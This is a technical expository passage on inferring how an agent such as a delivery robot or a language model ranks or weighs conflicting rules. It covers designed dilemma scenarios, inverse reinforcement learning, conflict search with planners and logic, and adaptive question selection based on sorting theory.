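The delivery robot's blocked pavement shows how. The robot can go round the barrier by the roadway, or take a detour that keeps it on the pavement and makes it late by d minutes. If w(R) is the penalty for that excursion on to the roadway and w(T) the penalty for each minute of delay, the robot takes the detour when

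d·w(T) < w(R), or equivalently w(R)/w(T) > d.

The length of the detour is therefore a boundary that the observer can move. Suppose the true ratio is 10.7, and the observer knows only that it is below 16. The robot takes an 8-minute detour, so the ratio is above 8. It then refuses a 12-minute detour, takes a 10-minute one and refuses an 11-minute one. These four answers narrow the ratio to between 10 and 11, and each further answer would halve the range. An observer who had to write all the scenarios in advance would need fifteen, with detours of 1 to 15 minutes, to reach the same precision.

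These one-against-one scenarios are enough to recover weights if the degree of violation can vary, but not if violations are yes-or-no. For n rules the observer needs n−1 ratios, such as P to R, R to G and G to T, and can multiply them to get the rest, though this also compounds errors. If each of the three ratios is 10% too low, the ratio of P to T will be about 27% too low, so it helps to measure an important ratio directly as well.

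The same series of questions tests for a strict ordering. A robot that ranks R strictly above T takes the detour at 8, 16 or 32 minutes, or any other length, so the observer never finds an upper end to the range. Repeating the series with an excursion twice as long checks the weighted model. If violations add up, the longest detour the robot accepts should double.

### Amin and Singh's choice of environments

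When a rule has no natural degrees, an observer can vary the probability of a violation instead of its size, for instance by making the agent choose between certainly being late and a 1% chance of touching a pedestrian. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a general method on such gambles. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Researchers had long regarded it as ill-posed, because infinitely many reward functions can explain what an agent does in one environment.

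Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts. Some reward functions differ only in notation, because they lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. They prove that this happens exactly when multiplying one function by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. The remaining ambiguity comes from too few experiments, and testing the agent in more environments can resolve it, with one exception. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly as if it had preferences, so no experiment can rule out indifference. Rule weights are more constrained than reward functions, because adding a constant to every weight changes choices. Adding 10 to each of the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, adds 20 to the total for an option that breaks two rules but only 10 for an option that breaks one.

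The method assumes an observer who can build any environment and see what the agent would do in each of its d states, whose rewards are unknown. The first stage finds the best and worst states by knockout. The observer pairs off the states, lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, and keeps the winners to find the best state or the losers to find the worst. In the second stage, the agent in each remaining state can either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If it stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The observer then adjusts α for that state and repeats, halving the uncertainty each time, as with the detours.

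The number of environments needed to find the reward of each of d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 21 environments are enough, but only if each one combines many comparisons. A dilemma usually poses just one, so the same comparisons would take nearly 900 dilemmas. The total is large mainly because there are many states to measure, since this precision requires only seven questions per state.

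Few observers can build any environment they like, so Amin and Singh also tested a restricted version in which the observer could only place walls in a ten-by-ten maze. In one of their examples, an agent always walks to square x. The observer can't tell whether the agent also values square y until it goes to y in a maze where x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent discounts rewards by 20% per step, as in their experiment, y must be worth more than about a fifth of x. Distance here has the same role as the length of the robot's detour.

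In the experiment, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best result from a single maze left an error above 5 on at least one square. With 25 mazes chosen at random, the error fell to about 0.97 and then seemed to stall, which Amin and Singh attribute to typical random mazes providing no further information. When a program chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the error fell to 0.27. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that ambiguity remains with only one environment or task, even when a human actively helps the agent to learn.

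### Rankings with a tolerance

Besides using weights or a strict ordering, a robot might rank the roadway rule above punctuality but ignore differences of less than a second. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models decisions of this kind. Each criterion has a threshold ε, and the choice between two options depends on the highest-ranked criterion on which they differ by more than ε. The model also allows for random error, and the method infers the criteria, their order and their thresholds from a record of choices.

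They applied it to the allocation of donor livers in the United States, using about 2.45 million comparisons between patients. Each patient had an estimated need (how few days they would survive without a transplant) and an estimated benefit (how many days a transplant would add). A single weighted score gave one day of need the same value as about 1.6 days of benefit, at every level. The ranked model put need first, with a threshold of about 65 days. Benefit could make up for a difference in need of less than 60 days at a nearly constant rate, but almost no amount of benefit could make up for a difference of more than 65 days.

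This matches American practice, in which hospitals receive offers for their sickest patients first and may then decline an organ in the hope of a more beneficial one. But the form of each model partly determines its result. A weighted score always trades one criterion for another at a constant rate, and a ranked model with a threshold always has a point beyond which the lower-ranked criterion stops mattering. A designed scenario would test the difference directly by comparing a patient with 80 days' greater need with one who would gain many additional years.

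Their simulated cancer study shows why such scenarios are worth designing. The simulated experts cared first about keeping a patient's white blood cell count above a limit and then about shrinking the tumour. On 1,000 new comparisons, the ranked model predicted the experts' choices 92.4% of the time, and a model with a single score predicted them 89.1% of the time. The single-score model was only about three points behind, even though the experts ranked their criteria, because the two models agreed on most of the comparisons.

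Tolerances leave a trace that neither a strict ordering nor weights can produce. Suppose the robot ignores differences of up to one second on the roadway and up to one minute of delay, and has three options:

| Option | Seconds on the roadway | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |

The roadway times for A and B differ by only 0.6 seconds, so the robot decides by lateness and picks A. It picks B over C for the same reason. But the times for A and C differ by 1.2 seconds, so it decides by the roadway rule and picks C over A. These choices form a cycle. Weighted sums and strict orderings both rank options from best to worst, so three error-free answers of this kind exclude both.

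### What comparisons of single cases leave out

A respondent may also weigh its rules most of the time and fall back on a ranking when the decision is hard. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who usually weighed five features. When these people were torn or indifferent but had to answer, they followed the most important feature that favoured one side. A program that assumed every answer came from weighing overestimated the top feature's weight in 38 of 40 runs, on average by 13% of the total weight. Compared with the correct decisions, decisions based on the program's weights would have lost about 1% of the available value on average and 17% in the worst case. Forced answers can therefore make a person who weighs features seem closer to following a strict ordering than they are.

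Letting people say that they are undecided removes the distortion and provides more information. A choice shows only which side of a plane the weights lie on, while "I'm torn" places them in a narrow band around that plane. In one set of simulations, 100 questions with this option left a total error of 0.014 across the five weights, compared with 0.16 for 100 forced choices. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, though, and Flanigan and Si warn that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

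Their main result concerns priorities that an observer cannot learn from comparing single cases, however many comparisons they collect. Suppose the robot delivers to two customers, Ann and Ben, on Monday and again on Tuesday, and can reach only one of them on time each day. Its fairness rule is that neither customer should get a late delivery on both days. The observer asks whom the robot should favour on Monday. The fairness rule favours whoever will get the late delivery on Tuesday. The scenario doesn't mention Tuesday, so the fairness considerations for Ann and Ben cancel out and the remaining rules decide.

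Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances exactly in this way, and the respondent treats all the possible backgrounds alike, the priority has no effect on the pattern of answers at any weight from zero to just short of the whole. In their example, a person cares almost entirely about equal shares and very slightly about family. The person favours the family member in every comparison, so a program that learns from these answers puts all the weight on family and gives the family member everything. The more the person cares about equality, the closer this rule comes to the worst possible one for them.

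If the balance is not exact, the priority does affect the answers, but an observer who takes each case separately will misread it. Suppose the robot should be on time for Ann on slightly more than half of the days. When each day is judged alone, the answer always favours Ann, so the observer infers a rule of always favouring her, which is nearly the opposite of a balanced share.

Flanigan and Si conclude that such priorities require richer questions than comparisons within one case. For the delivery robot, this means making the scenario larger. If the robot is late to Ben on both days under one option and late to each customer once under the other, fairness has its own entry in the violation profiles, and the observer can test it against any other rule in the usual way. A rule such as "be late on no more than one trip in twenty" also needs a larger scenario, because no single trip can break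 it.

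## Building scenarios in which chosen rules conflict

So far the observer has declared that a scenario sets one rule against another. This is easy in a written scenario, because the writer lists the options and states which rules each one breaks. But a robot in a street or a simulator can do anything its surroundings allow, including things the designer never considered, so the layout has to create the conflict and the observer has to check that it does.

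### Roadway against goods on twelve squares

The observer first chooses a violation profile for each of the two options. To set only R against G, the observer should give one option the profile (0, 1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1, 0).

Blocking the pavement, with roadway on one side of the barrier and cobbles on the other, does not force a choice between R and G, because the robot can also stand still. A robot with the order P, R, G, T will do so, since standing still breaks only the rule against lateness, which it ranks last. The observer then learns nothing about how R compares with G. A deadline that has already passed makes this worse, because every option is then late and standing still beats both detours under any ranking.

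The designer therefore needs a reason for the robot to move that doesn't depend on T. Suppose the robot is carrying ice cream, which melts unless it reaches the address within a certain number of steps. The robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on this grid:

| Near side | Middle | Far side |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Roadway | Address |
| Pavement | Roadway | Pavement |
| Pavement | Roadway | Pavement |
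| Pavement | Footbridge | Pavement |

Going straight across the roadway takes 2 steps, while the footbridge route takes 8: three down, two across and three up. The designer can then search through values of the two remaining parameters, how long the ice cream lasts and the deadline, to find ones that produce the desired conflict.

| Ice cream lasts | Deadline | Roadway route breaks | Footbridge route breaks | Conflict |
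|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps or more | 8 steps or more | R | nothing | none |
| 8 steps or more | 2 to 7 steps | R | T | R against T |
| 2 to 7 steps | 2 to 7 steps | R | G and T | R against G and T |
| 2 to 7 steps | 8 steps or more | R | G | R against G |
| under 2 steps | 2 to 7 steps | R and G | G and T | R against T |

Ice cream that lasts 5 steps and a deadline of 10 steps give the intended conflict. The designer can confirm this with a planner, a program that searches for a route meeting stated requirements, by asking it for three routes:

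- one that breaks R and no other rule;
- one that breaks G and no other rule;
- one that keeps both R and G, whatever it does to P and T.

The planner should find the first two plans but not the last. If it can't find the last, every plan open to the robot breaks R or G, and so is no better on any rule than one of the two intended options. No strict ordering or set of positive weights would then rank another plan above both of them. The last search would find a route that breaks nothing, and also a third option such as standing still at the barrier, which breaks only T. On the grid it finds nothing, because keeping off the roadway takes 8 steps and the ice cream lasts 5.

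A planner can only rule out moves that its model contains. If the start square were a shop with a freezer, the robot could put the ice cream back and only be late, but the planner would miss this option if its model left out the freezer. The планner must also search more widely when rules can be broken to different degrees, because a robot that weighs its rules may prefer a route with slightly melted ice cream and a shorter stretch of roadway to either intended option.

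The designer next checks that the two options differ on no other rule. The grid has no pedestrians and both routes meet the deadline, so P and T are the same for both. But the robot may follow rules that the observer hasn't listed. A robot that saves its battery would cross the roadway because 2 steps use less power than 8, and the observer would wrongly conclude that G ranks above R. Traffic would also make the roadway a risk to G, since a car might hit the robot and crush the parcel. The designer can avoid this by leaving the road empty, provided the robot can see that it is.

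A second layout can distinguish a robot that is ranking the rules from one that is saving its battery. Here the short route is a cobbled passage that would crack an ice-cream cake, and the long route is a loop of roadway. The cake stays frozen just long enough to survive the loop. A robot that puts R first takes the long route in the original layout and the short route in this one. A robot that saves its battery takes the short route both times.

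Finally, the designer varies details that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, the flavour of the ice cream or which side of the grid the robot starts on. Otherwise a habit of turning left could be mistaken for a priority. The designer reruns the planner after each change, because even a small one can remove the conflict. For example, moving the footbridge up one row shortens the detour to 6 steps, which is still too long for the ice cream, but moving it up two rows shortens the detour to 4 steps, and the robot can then keep every rule.

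### When two rules cannot be separated

Some conflicts are impossible to build. If a town's roads are rough enough that any trip on them ruins the goods, no option can break R and keep G, so the planner's first search fails on every layout.

The observer can still test the other five pairs. To set R against T, for example, the observer can use two options that both ruin the goods, where one takes the roadway and the other crosses cobbles that also make the robot late. As before, the missing pair, R and G, matters only if its two rules are neighbours in the ranking. They are neighbours in the robot's true order, so the orders P, R, G, T and P, G, R, T predict the same choice in every situation the town can produce.

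This is harmless while the robot stays there. If its makers send it to a city with smooth roads, it will let the ice cream melt under one ranking and go out among the cars to save it under the other. Even ten thousand more tests in the first town would not have shown which it would do.

If the robot uses weights, the observer can get round the problem by measuring both rules in minutes of delay. One series of scenarios measures the longest delay the robot accepts to keep off the roadway when the goods are ruined either way. Another measures the longest delay it accepts to protect the goods. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the ratio of R's weight to G's. A strictly ordered robot that ranks T last accepts any delay in both series, so no ratio can be calculated.

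Other rules are inseparable by definition. Chang and colleagues include a rule that the car stay within the drivable area and another that it stay in its lane. A car that has left the drivable area has always left its lane too. If the two rules are neighbours in the ranking, swapping them never changes what the car does, so the observer needn't find out which comes first. Designers should worry about rules that happen not to conflict in the test environment but could conflict elsewhere.

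### Searching logical goals for a clash

A designer working with many rules may not know which circumstances bring them into conflict. Requirements engineers, who write down what a system must do before anyone builds it, have methods for finding them. *ACoRe* (2023) uses the example of a mine pump with two goals, to switch off when there is methane and to run when the water is high. These goals conflict when high water and methane occur together.

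Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018), in *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification*, automated the search for such circumstances. They write the goals in temporal logic, along with facts about the world, and look for a boundary condition, a formula B that meets three requirements:

- B, the facts and all the goals together are contradictory.
- Leaving out any one goal removes the contradiction.
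- B is not simply the statement that the goals fail.

These requirements are close to the planner's three searches. R and G produce the contradiction if no course of events keeps both, and leaving out R removes it if some course of events keeps G. The designer must include P and T among the facts when looking for an option that breaks only R or only G, because the option must keep them, but must leave them out when looking for the contradiction. Otherwise the search would accept the faulty layout with the barrier and the cobbles, because a robot that is never late can't stand still.

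The program starts with every component of the formulas for the goals and facts, and their negations. In each round it joins some formulas with words such as "and", "or" and "until", swaps parts between them and makes random changes. It then scores the results and keeps the best. A formula gets one point for producing the contradiction, up to one point depending on how many goals remove the contradiction when left out, half a point for not being a plain negation, and a small bonus for brevity. A solver checks each requirement, so a formula that passes them all is a boundary condition.

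Degiovanni and colleagues ran the program ten times on each of 16 specifications. It found a boundary condition in 115 of the 160 runs, and in at least three runs for every specification. Small specifications took seconds, but one run on a larger specification took more than nine hours to reach its best formula. The search is not exhaustive, so a run that finds nothing does not prove that the goals are compatible.

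A boundary condition may also describe an avoidable mistake rather than a dilemma. In the paper's example, a controller operates the gate at a railway crossing. The goals are to close the gate whenever a train approaches and never to have a car and a train on the crossing together. The program's boundary condition describes the gate being open while a train is on the crossing. But the controller decides whether the gate is open, and cars in this model can enter only through an open gate. If the controller always closes the gate for an approaching train, it also prevents every later collision, so it never has to choose between the goals.

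*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) gives a similar formula for the mine pump. It holds if the water is high at the start and the pump then stays off, or if the pump ever runs after methane appears. This nearly restates that one of the goals fails, but is just different enough to meet the third requirement. Dilemma designers therefore need a fourth requirement, that the formula mention only things outside the respondent's control. The combination of high water and methane meets this requirement.

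Building a scenario also still requires a planner, because a logical solver can return any consistent course of events, including one in which a pedestrian happens to step aside at the right moment, whereas a dilemma requires options the respondent can bring about itself. One clash can have many boundary conditions, so it helps to remove duplicates before building any scenarios. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) offers a filter for this.

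### Sampling traffic scenes

Driving involves too many speeds, distances and manoeuvres for a designer to set each one by hand. Chang and colleagues describe their scenes in Scenic, a programming language that allows a range instead of a fixed value. A program might have a car brake with anywhere from half to full force, and each run uses a value picked from that range.

Chang and colleagues' generator writes the program from a short specification of the map, the tested car's manoeuvre, and the type, position and manoeuvre of every other road user. Up to three other road users give more than a million combinations. To choose among them, Chang and colleagues count the attributes on which two scenes differ, and repeatedly add the scene that is least like any already chosen. They picked 100 of the 1,616 possible scenes with two other vehicles, and 100 of the 3,232 that also include a pedestrian.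 Every scene they left out differs from a chosen one in at most two attributes.

Ordinary manoeuvres seldom produce emergencies, so the scenarios also include 27 near-accidents based on collision reports that California publishes. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned a one-paragraph summary of each report into a program in about 30 seconds, and most of the programs needed only minor corrections by hand.

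A search program then tried 30 settings for each scene, using earlier results to look for settings in which the car would break more rules or more important ones. The search produced hundreds of different combinations of broken rules.

The method covers traffic situations thoroughly, but it doesn't establish that rules conflict in them. A car may break a rule because it has to or because it drives badly. In the common scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 77% of runs, and a driver trained by reinforcement learning did so in 97%. The search chose settings separately for each driver, so the runs don't match exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the second driver broke many rules it could have kept.

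In one scene, the tested car drives straight through a junction while an oncoming vehicle turns left across its path. In one run it hits the vehicle and also breaks the rules on clearance and time to collision. In another it swerves and leaves its lane, the correct side of the road and the drivable area. These runs still do not show that the car had to choose between the two sets of three rules. The car in each run may not have been able to do what it did in the other, and braking might have avoided both outcomes.

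To turn the scene into a dilemma, a designer would fix the settings so that a planner can find both the collision and the swerve, but no trajectory that obeys both sets of rules. Each choice would still break three rules, so a swerve would show only that at least one of the rules broken by the collision ranks above all those broken by the swerve.

### Dilemmas written by language models

Language models can write scenarios in very large numbers and on many subjects besides traffic. The largest effort of this kind is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, which looks for gaps and contradictions in the documents that specify how AI models should behave.

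The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had a language model write a user's question that an assistant could answer only by trading one value off against the other. Many of these questions were mild, so they had the model write two more versions of each, one leaning heavily towards each value, which tripled the number of questions. They divided the writing about equally among three models, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, because each had its own style and tended towards different topics. After removing refusals and unfinished attempts, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

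To select scenarios, the researchers then had twelve models from four companies answer every question. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme favour, and placed each model's answer on it. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value and kept a scenario if the larger of the two was at least 1.5, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. They also removed near-duplicates, preferring the version that divided the models most, which left 43,960 scenarios.

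Selecting scenarios on which models disagree is a good way to find faults in a specification. In 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, all five of the OpenAI models tested failed to comply with OpenAI's specification, compared with 5.1% of the scenarios that divided them most. This method is less suitable for working out how a single model ranks its values, because it leaves out scenarios in which all twelve models protect the same value, even though these show what every model puts first.

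The random pairs are also too few to identify a ranking. They cover less than 3% of the nearly 5.5 million possible pairs in a list of 3,307 values. High-risk biological and chemical scenarios are underrepresented because safety systems blocked many requests for them.

This pipeline has no step equivalent to the planner, and an assistant's free-form answer may satisfy both values at once. Such an answer would score highly on both scales, so a designer could discard any scenario in which some model gives one. The published filter uses only how far the models disagree.

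The labels can be wrong too. In one scenario, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. The intended conflict is between sticking to the task and optimising the business, but most readers would notice that honesty is also involved. A model that adds a caveat may be protecting the business or telling the truth, and the label covers only the first possibility.

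Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, check for both problems. They use 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges them in a circle where neighbours share a motivation and values far apart tend to conflict. They draw each pair of values from two of the circle's four broad groups. A language model writes a first-person story that ends with a request for advice, along with a short answer for each side. In one story, the organiser of a town's summer festival must decide whether to allow a night-time water-sports show over a bay where seagrass is recovering.

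Three language models then judge every scenario. A scenario is kept only if the sides genuinely conflict, both are about equally defensible, the wording favours neither, and each side mainly expresses the intended value. The judges may also list up to four secondary values for each side. Like violation profiles, these lists show where the options differ on values other than the chosen pair. Poole and Jahanbakhsh record these extra differences but don't remove scenarios because of them, so some of the 1,501 scenarios they kept may well be several-rule scenarios. GPT-5 both wrote scenarios and judged them, so it could have missed the same consideration twice.

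Scenarios in which both sides seem equally defensible are useful for measuring weights, because they lie close to the point where a respondent would switch. But requiring balance excludes lopsided cases, such as one second on the roadway against a whole day's delay, which are the clearest way to tell a strict ordering from weights.

Their choice of pairs also leaves a gap, because it covers 132 of the 171 possible pairs and omits those within a group. Values in the same group share a motivation, so a person may well rank them close together, and values ranked next to each other are the pairs that need their own scenario.

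Poole and Jahanbakhsh also looked for the same tensions in real use. Among 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, a classifier found 92 requests for personal advice, and 23 of these (a quarter) involved a conflict between values from different groups. That is only about one in 430 of all the messages, though conflicts may also arise in other kinds of request or later in a conversation.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, rely more heavily on Schwartz's theory. They use an earlier version with ten values and form 12 pairs from opposite sides of the circle. Four pairs set power and achievement against universalism and benevolence. The other eight set self-direction, stimulation and hedonism against security, conformity and tradition, leaving out hedonism against security because the theory puts hedonism's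 main tensions elsewhere.

For each pair they wrote three templates, one each for public, professional and personal life. In a template for power against universalism, a country plans a project that will secure its dominance of the region but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o fills in details, such as whether the project is a dam, a canal or an industrial zone, and writes the story, but the template and the experimental condition fix the structure of the choice. The 36 templates produce 1,440 questions. This method gives the designer more control than asking a model to invent the whole dilemma, because the wording can vary while the intended conflict stays the same.

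Ten values form 45 pairs, so twelve pairs are still too few to rank them. The twelve also fall into two separate sets, because power, achievement, universalism and benevolence are paired only with one another, and so are the other six values. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless report a single ranking from 1 to 10 for two of the models they tested. GPT-5.2's ranking has security first and universalism second, based on a language model's ratings of how strongly the answers express each value. None of the 1,440 questions requires a model to choose between security and universalism, and no chain of choices connects the two.

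## Choosing the next scenario from the answers so far

A fixed set of scenarios has to cover all six pairs of the robot's rules. An observer who waits for each answer before choosing the next scenario can use fewer, because some answers make other scenarios unnecessary.

### Expected information gain

The procedure is a loop:

1. List the rankings that are still possible, with a probability for each.
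2. For every scenario it is feasible to build, calculate how much the answer would narrow the list on average.
3. Pose the scenario with the highest score.
4. Remove the rankings that the answer rules out, or lower their probabilities if the respondent sometimes makes mistakes, and return to step 2.

The usual score in step 2 is expected information gain. It measures the observer's uncertainty by its entropy, in bits:

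H = −Σ p·log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the rankings and p is the probability of each. For 24 equally likely orderings, the entropy is log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits. When only one ordering remains, it is zero. The score of a scenario is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

gain = H(now) − Σ p(a)·H(after answer a).

If the scenario has two options and the respondent makes no mistakes, this depends only on how evenly the scenario divides the list. Let q be the probability that the robot picks the first option, given the rankings still on the list. Then

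gain = −q·log₂ q − (1−q)·log₂(1−q).

The gain reaches its maximum of 1 bit when q is one half. It is zero when every remaining ranking predicts the same choice, so the loop would never select the clear-pavement scenario.

The delivery robot's 25 possible conflicts are of four kinds, which score as follows when all 24 orderings are equally likely.

| Scenario | Orderings left after each answer | Gain in bits |
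|---|---|---|
| One rule against one | 12 or 12 | 1 |
| Two rules against two | 12 or 12 | 1 |
| One rule against two | 8 or 16 | 0.92 |
| One rule against three | 6 or 18 | 0.81 |

Setting P against the other three rules yields a lot of information only if the robot protects P. That answer means P ranks first, which leaves 6 orderings, a gain of 2 bits. But only a quarter of the orderings put P first. The other answer leaves 18 orderings, a gain of about 0.42 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits.

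The scores change with every answer. Suppose the observer starts with P against R and learns that P ranks higher, which leaves 12 orderings. G against T still divides them evenly and scores 1 bit. R against T now scores 0.92 bits, because R is known to rank below P and so ranks above T in only 4 of the 12. P against G and T together rises from 0.92 to 1 bit, because P ranks above both in exactly half of the remaining orderings.

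Equal probabilities suit an observer who knows nothing about the robot. Suppose instead that its makers have published the order P, R, G, T, and the observer gives this a 70% chance of being true and splits the remaining 30% equally among the other 23 orderings. A one-against-one scenario now scores only 0.63 bits, because the observer can already guess the answer. P against the other three scores 0.79 bits, the highest of all 25 conflicts. Few of the rival orderings put P first, so if the robot protects P, its choice strongly supports the published order.

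### The question tree for four rules

The table gives a complete plan for finding the robot's ordering with one-against-one scenarios. The first two questions are always P against R and G against T, and the third compares the two winners. The first column lists the results of these three questions, and the rest of each row depends on them.

| Results of questions 1 to 3 | Question 4 | Ordering if the first rule named in question 4 wins | Otherwise, question 5 | Ordering if the first rule named in question 5 wins, or loses |
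|---|---|---|---|---|
| P over R, G over T, P over G | R against G | P, R, G, T | R against T | P, G, R, T or P, G, T, R |
| P over R, G over T, G over P | T against P | G, T, P, R | T against R | G, P, T, R or G, P, R, T |
| P over R, T over G, P over T | R against T | P, R, T, G | R against G | P, T, R, G or P, T, G, R |
| P over R, T over G, T over P | G against P | T, G, P, R | G against R | T, P, G, R or T, P, R, G |
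| R over P, G over T, R over G | P against G | R, P, G, T | P against T | R, G, P, T or R, G, T, P |
| R over P, G over T, G over R | T against R | G, T, R, P | T against P | G, R, T, P or G, R, P, T |
| R over P, T over G, R over T | P against T | R, P, T, G | P against G | R, T, P, G or R, T, G, P |
| R over P, T over G, T over R | G against R | T, G, R, P | G against P | T, R, G, P or T, R, P, G |

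Choosing scenarios this way identifies any ordering in at most five, while the fixed design uses six. Eight of the 24 orderings take four, including the robot's true order. In its case, the first three answers reduce the candidates from 24 to 12, then 6, then 3, and the fourth, which shows that R outranks G, leaves one.

Each of the first three questions divides the list in half. That leaves three orderings, which can't be split evenly, so the fourth question scores 0.92 bits.

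A question with a slightly lower score can work just as well. An observer who asked R against T second, for 0.92 bits instead of 1, could still finish within five questions, and eight of the orderings would again take only four. A larger drop in score can add a question. If the observer starts with P against the other three rules and P loses, 18 orderings remain, and four more questions can distinguish only 16. The total may then reach six, which is no better than the fixed design.

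Choosing questions one at a time also has drawbacks. The designer has to build a scenario and check it with the planner between answers, although the first two questions here don't depend on each other and can go out together. Unlike the fixed set, the tree can't reveal that a robot has no ordering, because every series of answers leads to an ordering.

### Longer lists of rules

With k questions, each with two possible answers, there are 2ᵏ possible series of answers. The observer can tell all n! orderings of n rules apart only if each ordering produces a different series, so 2ᵏ must be at least n!, and the worst case takes at least log₂(n!) questions. Better scenarios cannot lower this minimum, because it depends only on the number of orderings and on each question having two possible answers. Ten rules have about 3.6 million orderings, or 21.8 bits, so the worst case takes at least 22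 questions.

| Number of rules | Scenarios in a fixed set | Lower bound on questions | Questions by repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| 19 | 171 | 57 | 64 |

Repeated halving finds the top rule first, using scenarios that each involve several rules. With ten rules, one option breaks five and the other breaks the remaining five. The robot's choice depends on the highest-ranked rule, so it protects the half that contains that rule. The observer then divides that half in two and continues until one rule remains, which takes at most four questions. From then on, both options keep the top rule, and the observer repeats the search among the other nine. The search takes at most 4 questions each for ten and nine rules, 3 each for eight down to five, 2 each for four and three, and 1 for the last two, for a total of at most 25.

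Scenarios that break five rules on each side may be very hard to build, but the observer can also rank ten rules in 25 questions with one-against-one scenarios. The observer keeps a sorted list and places each new rule by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on until its place is found. Merge insertion, a more elaborate sorting method from 1959, needs only 22 questions for ten rules, which equals the lower bound.

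An observer often knows part of the ranking at the start. For instance, a rulebook may rank most of its rules and leave some pairs open. Computer scientists call the remaining task sorting under partial information. If e orderings fit what the observer knows, the observer needs at least log₂ e more questions in the worst case. To choose those questions well, the observer needs to know, for each pair of rules, how many of the e orderings rank one above the other.

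With 19 rules there may be up to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orderings, too many to list, but a program can count them by working through the sets of rules that could fill the top places. For each set, it takes every rule that could come last, counts the ways to order the others, and adds up those counts. One pass from the top and one from the bottom then give, for every pair of rules, the number of orderings that put one above the other. *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (Gupta, 2026) uses this method, which involves at most 524,288 sets for 19 rules.

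Even this becomes impractical for much longer lists, because exact counting is #P-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information* (van der Hoog and Rutschmann, 2024) gives an algorithm that plans the questions without counting and keeps their number within a constant factor of the lower bound.

### How even the best question can be

The observer can't always find a question that divides the remaining orderings in half. If every question did, the observer would always reach the lower bound. Before the robot's fourth question, the observer knows that P ranks first and G ranks above T, but R could be above both G and T, between them or below both. Asking about R against G splits these three orderings one to two, and so does asking about R against T.

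The 1/3–2/3 conjecture holds that this is the worst case. Under the conjecture, any finite list with a partly known ranking and at least two possible orderings contains a pair of items for which each possible result of comparing them fits at least a third of those orderings. Sergey Kislitsyn proposed it in 1968 and Michael Fredman independently in the 1970s, both because of its relevance to sorting.

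For an observer, this would mean that there is always a one-against-one scenario that eliminates at least a third of the candidates, whatever the answer. If the observer could always build that scenario, the number of questions would never exceed about 1.71 times the lower bound. However, the conjecture doesn't cover every candidate set, because some several-rule answers, such as "P or G ranks above R", don't amount to a partial ranking.

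In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved a weaker version, with 3/11 (about 0.273) in place of a third. Graham Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised this to about 0.276 in 1995. Progress then stopped for more than 30 years, because the conjecture is false for infinite lists and no known method could distinguish finite lists from infinite ones.

A poor choice of questions produces a small version of the infinite example. Suppose the observer asks only about the three pairs that are not neighbours in the robot's true order: P against G, P against T, and R against T. Five orderings remain possible: the true order (P, R, G, T), three that swap one pair of neighbours, and one that swaps both P with R and G with T. Asking about R against G would split these five one to four, while asking about either P against R or G against T would split them two to three.

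In a very long list where only the order of neighbouring rules is unsettled, questions near the middle split the possible orderings about 28 to 72, and questions at the ends split them about 38 to 62. An infinite list has no ends, so its best question eliminates only about 28% of the orderings in the worst case, and the exact figure equals the 1995 bound.

*Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3-2/3 Conjecture* (Aires, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first general improvement on that bound. The proof averages each item's position over all the remaining orderings, sorts the items by those averages, and measures how far each average is from the item's place in the sorted list. In a long list, this difference shrinks to zero in the middle but not near the ends, so it can be used to find better questions near the ends.

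The improvement is tiny, and Aires and colleagues do not specify its size. But they also prove the full conjecture for every list whose largest group of mutually unranked items is big enough. An earlier result by Max Aires and Jeff Kahn covers lists where such groups are small but some item is unranked against very many others. The conjecture therefore remains open only for lists where every item is unranked against a limited number of others.

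In a companion paper, *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture* (2026), Aires proves that the best split approaches one half as the largest group of mutually unranked items grows. An observer with a long list and few answers can therefore expect nearly even splits. Uneven splits come later, when most of the ranking is settled.

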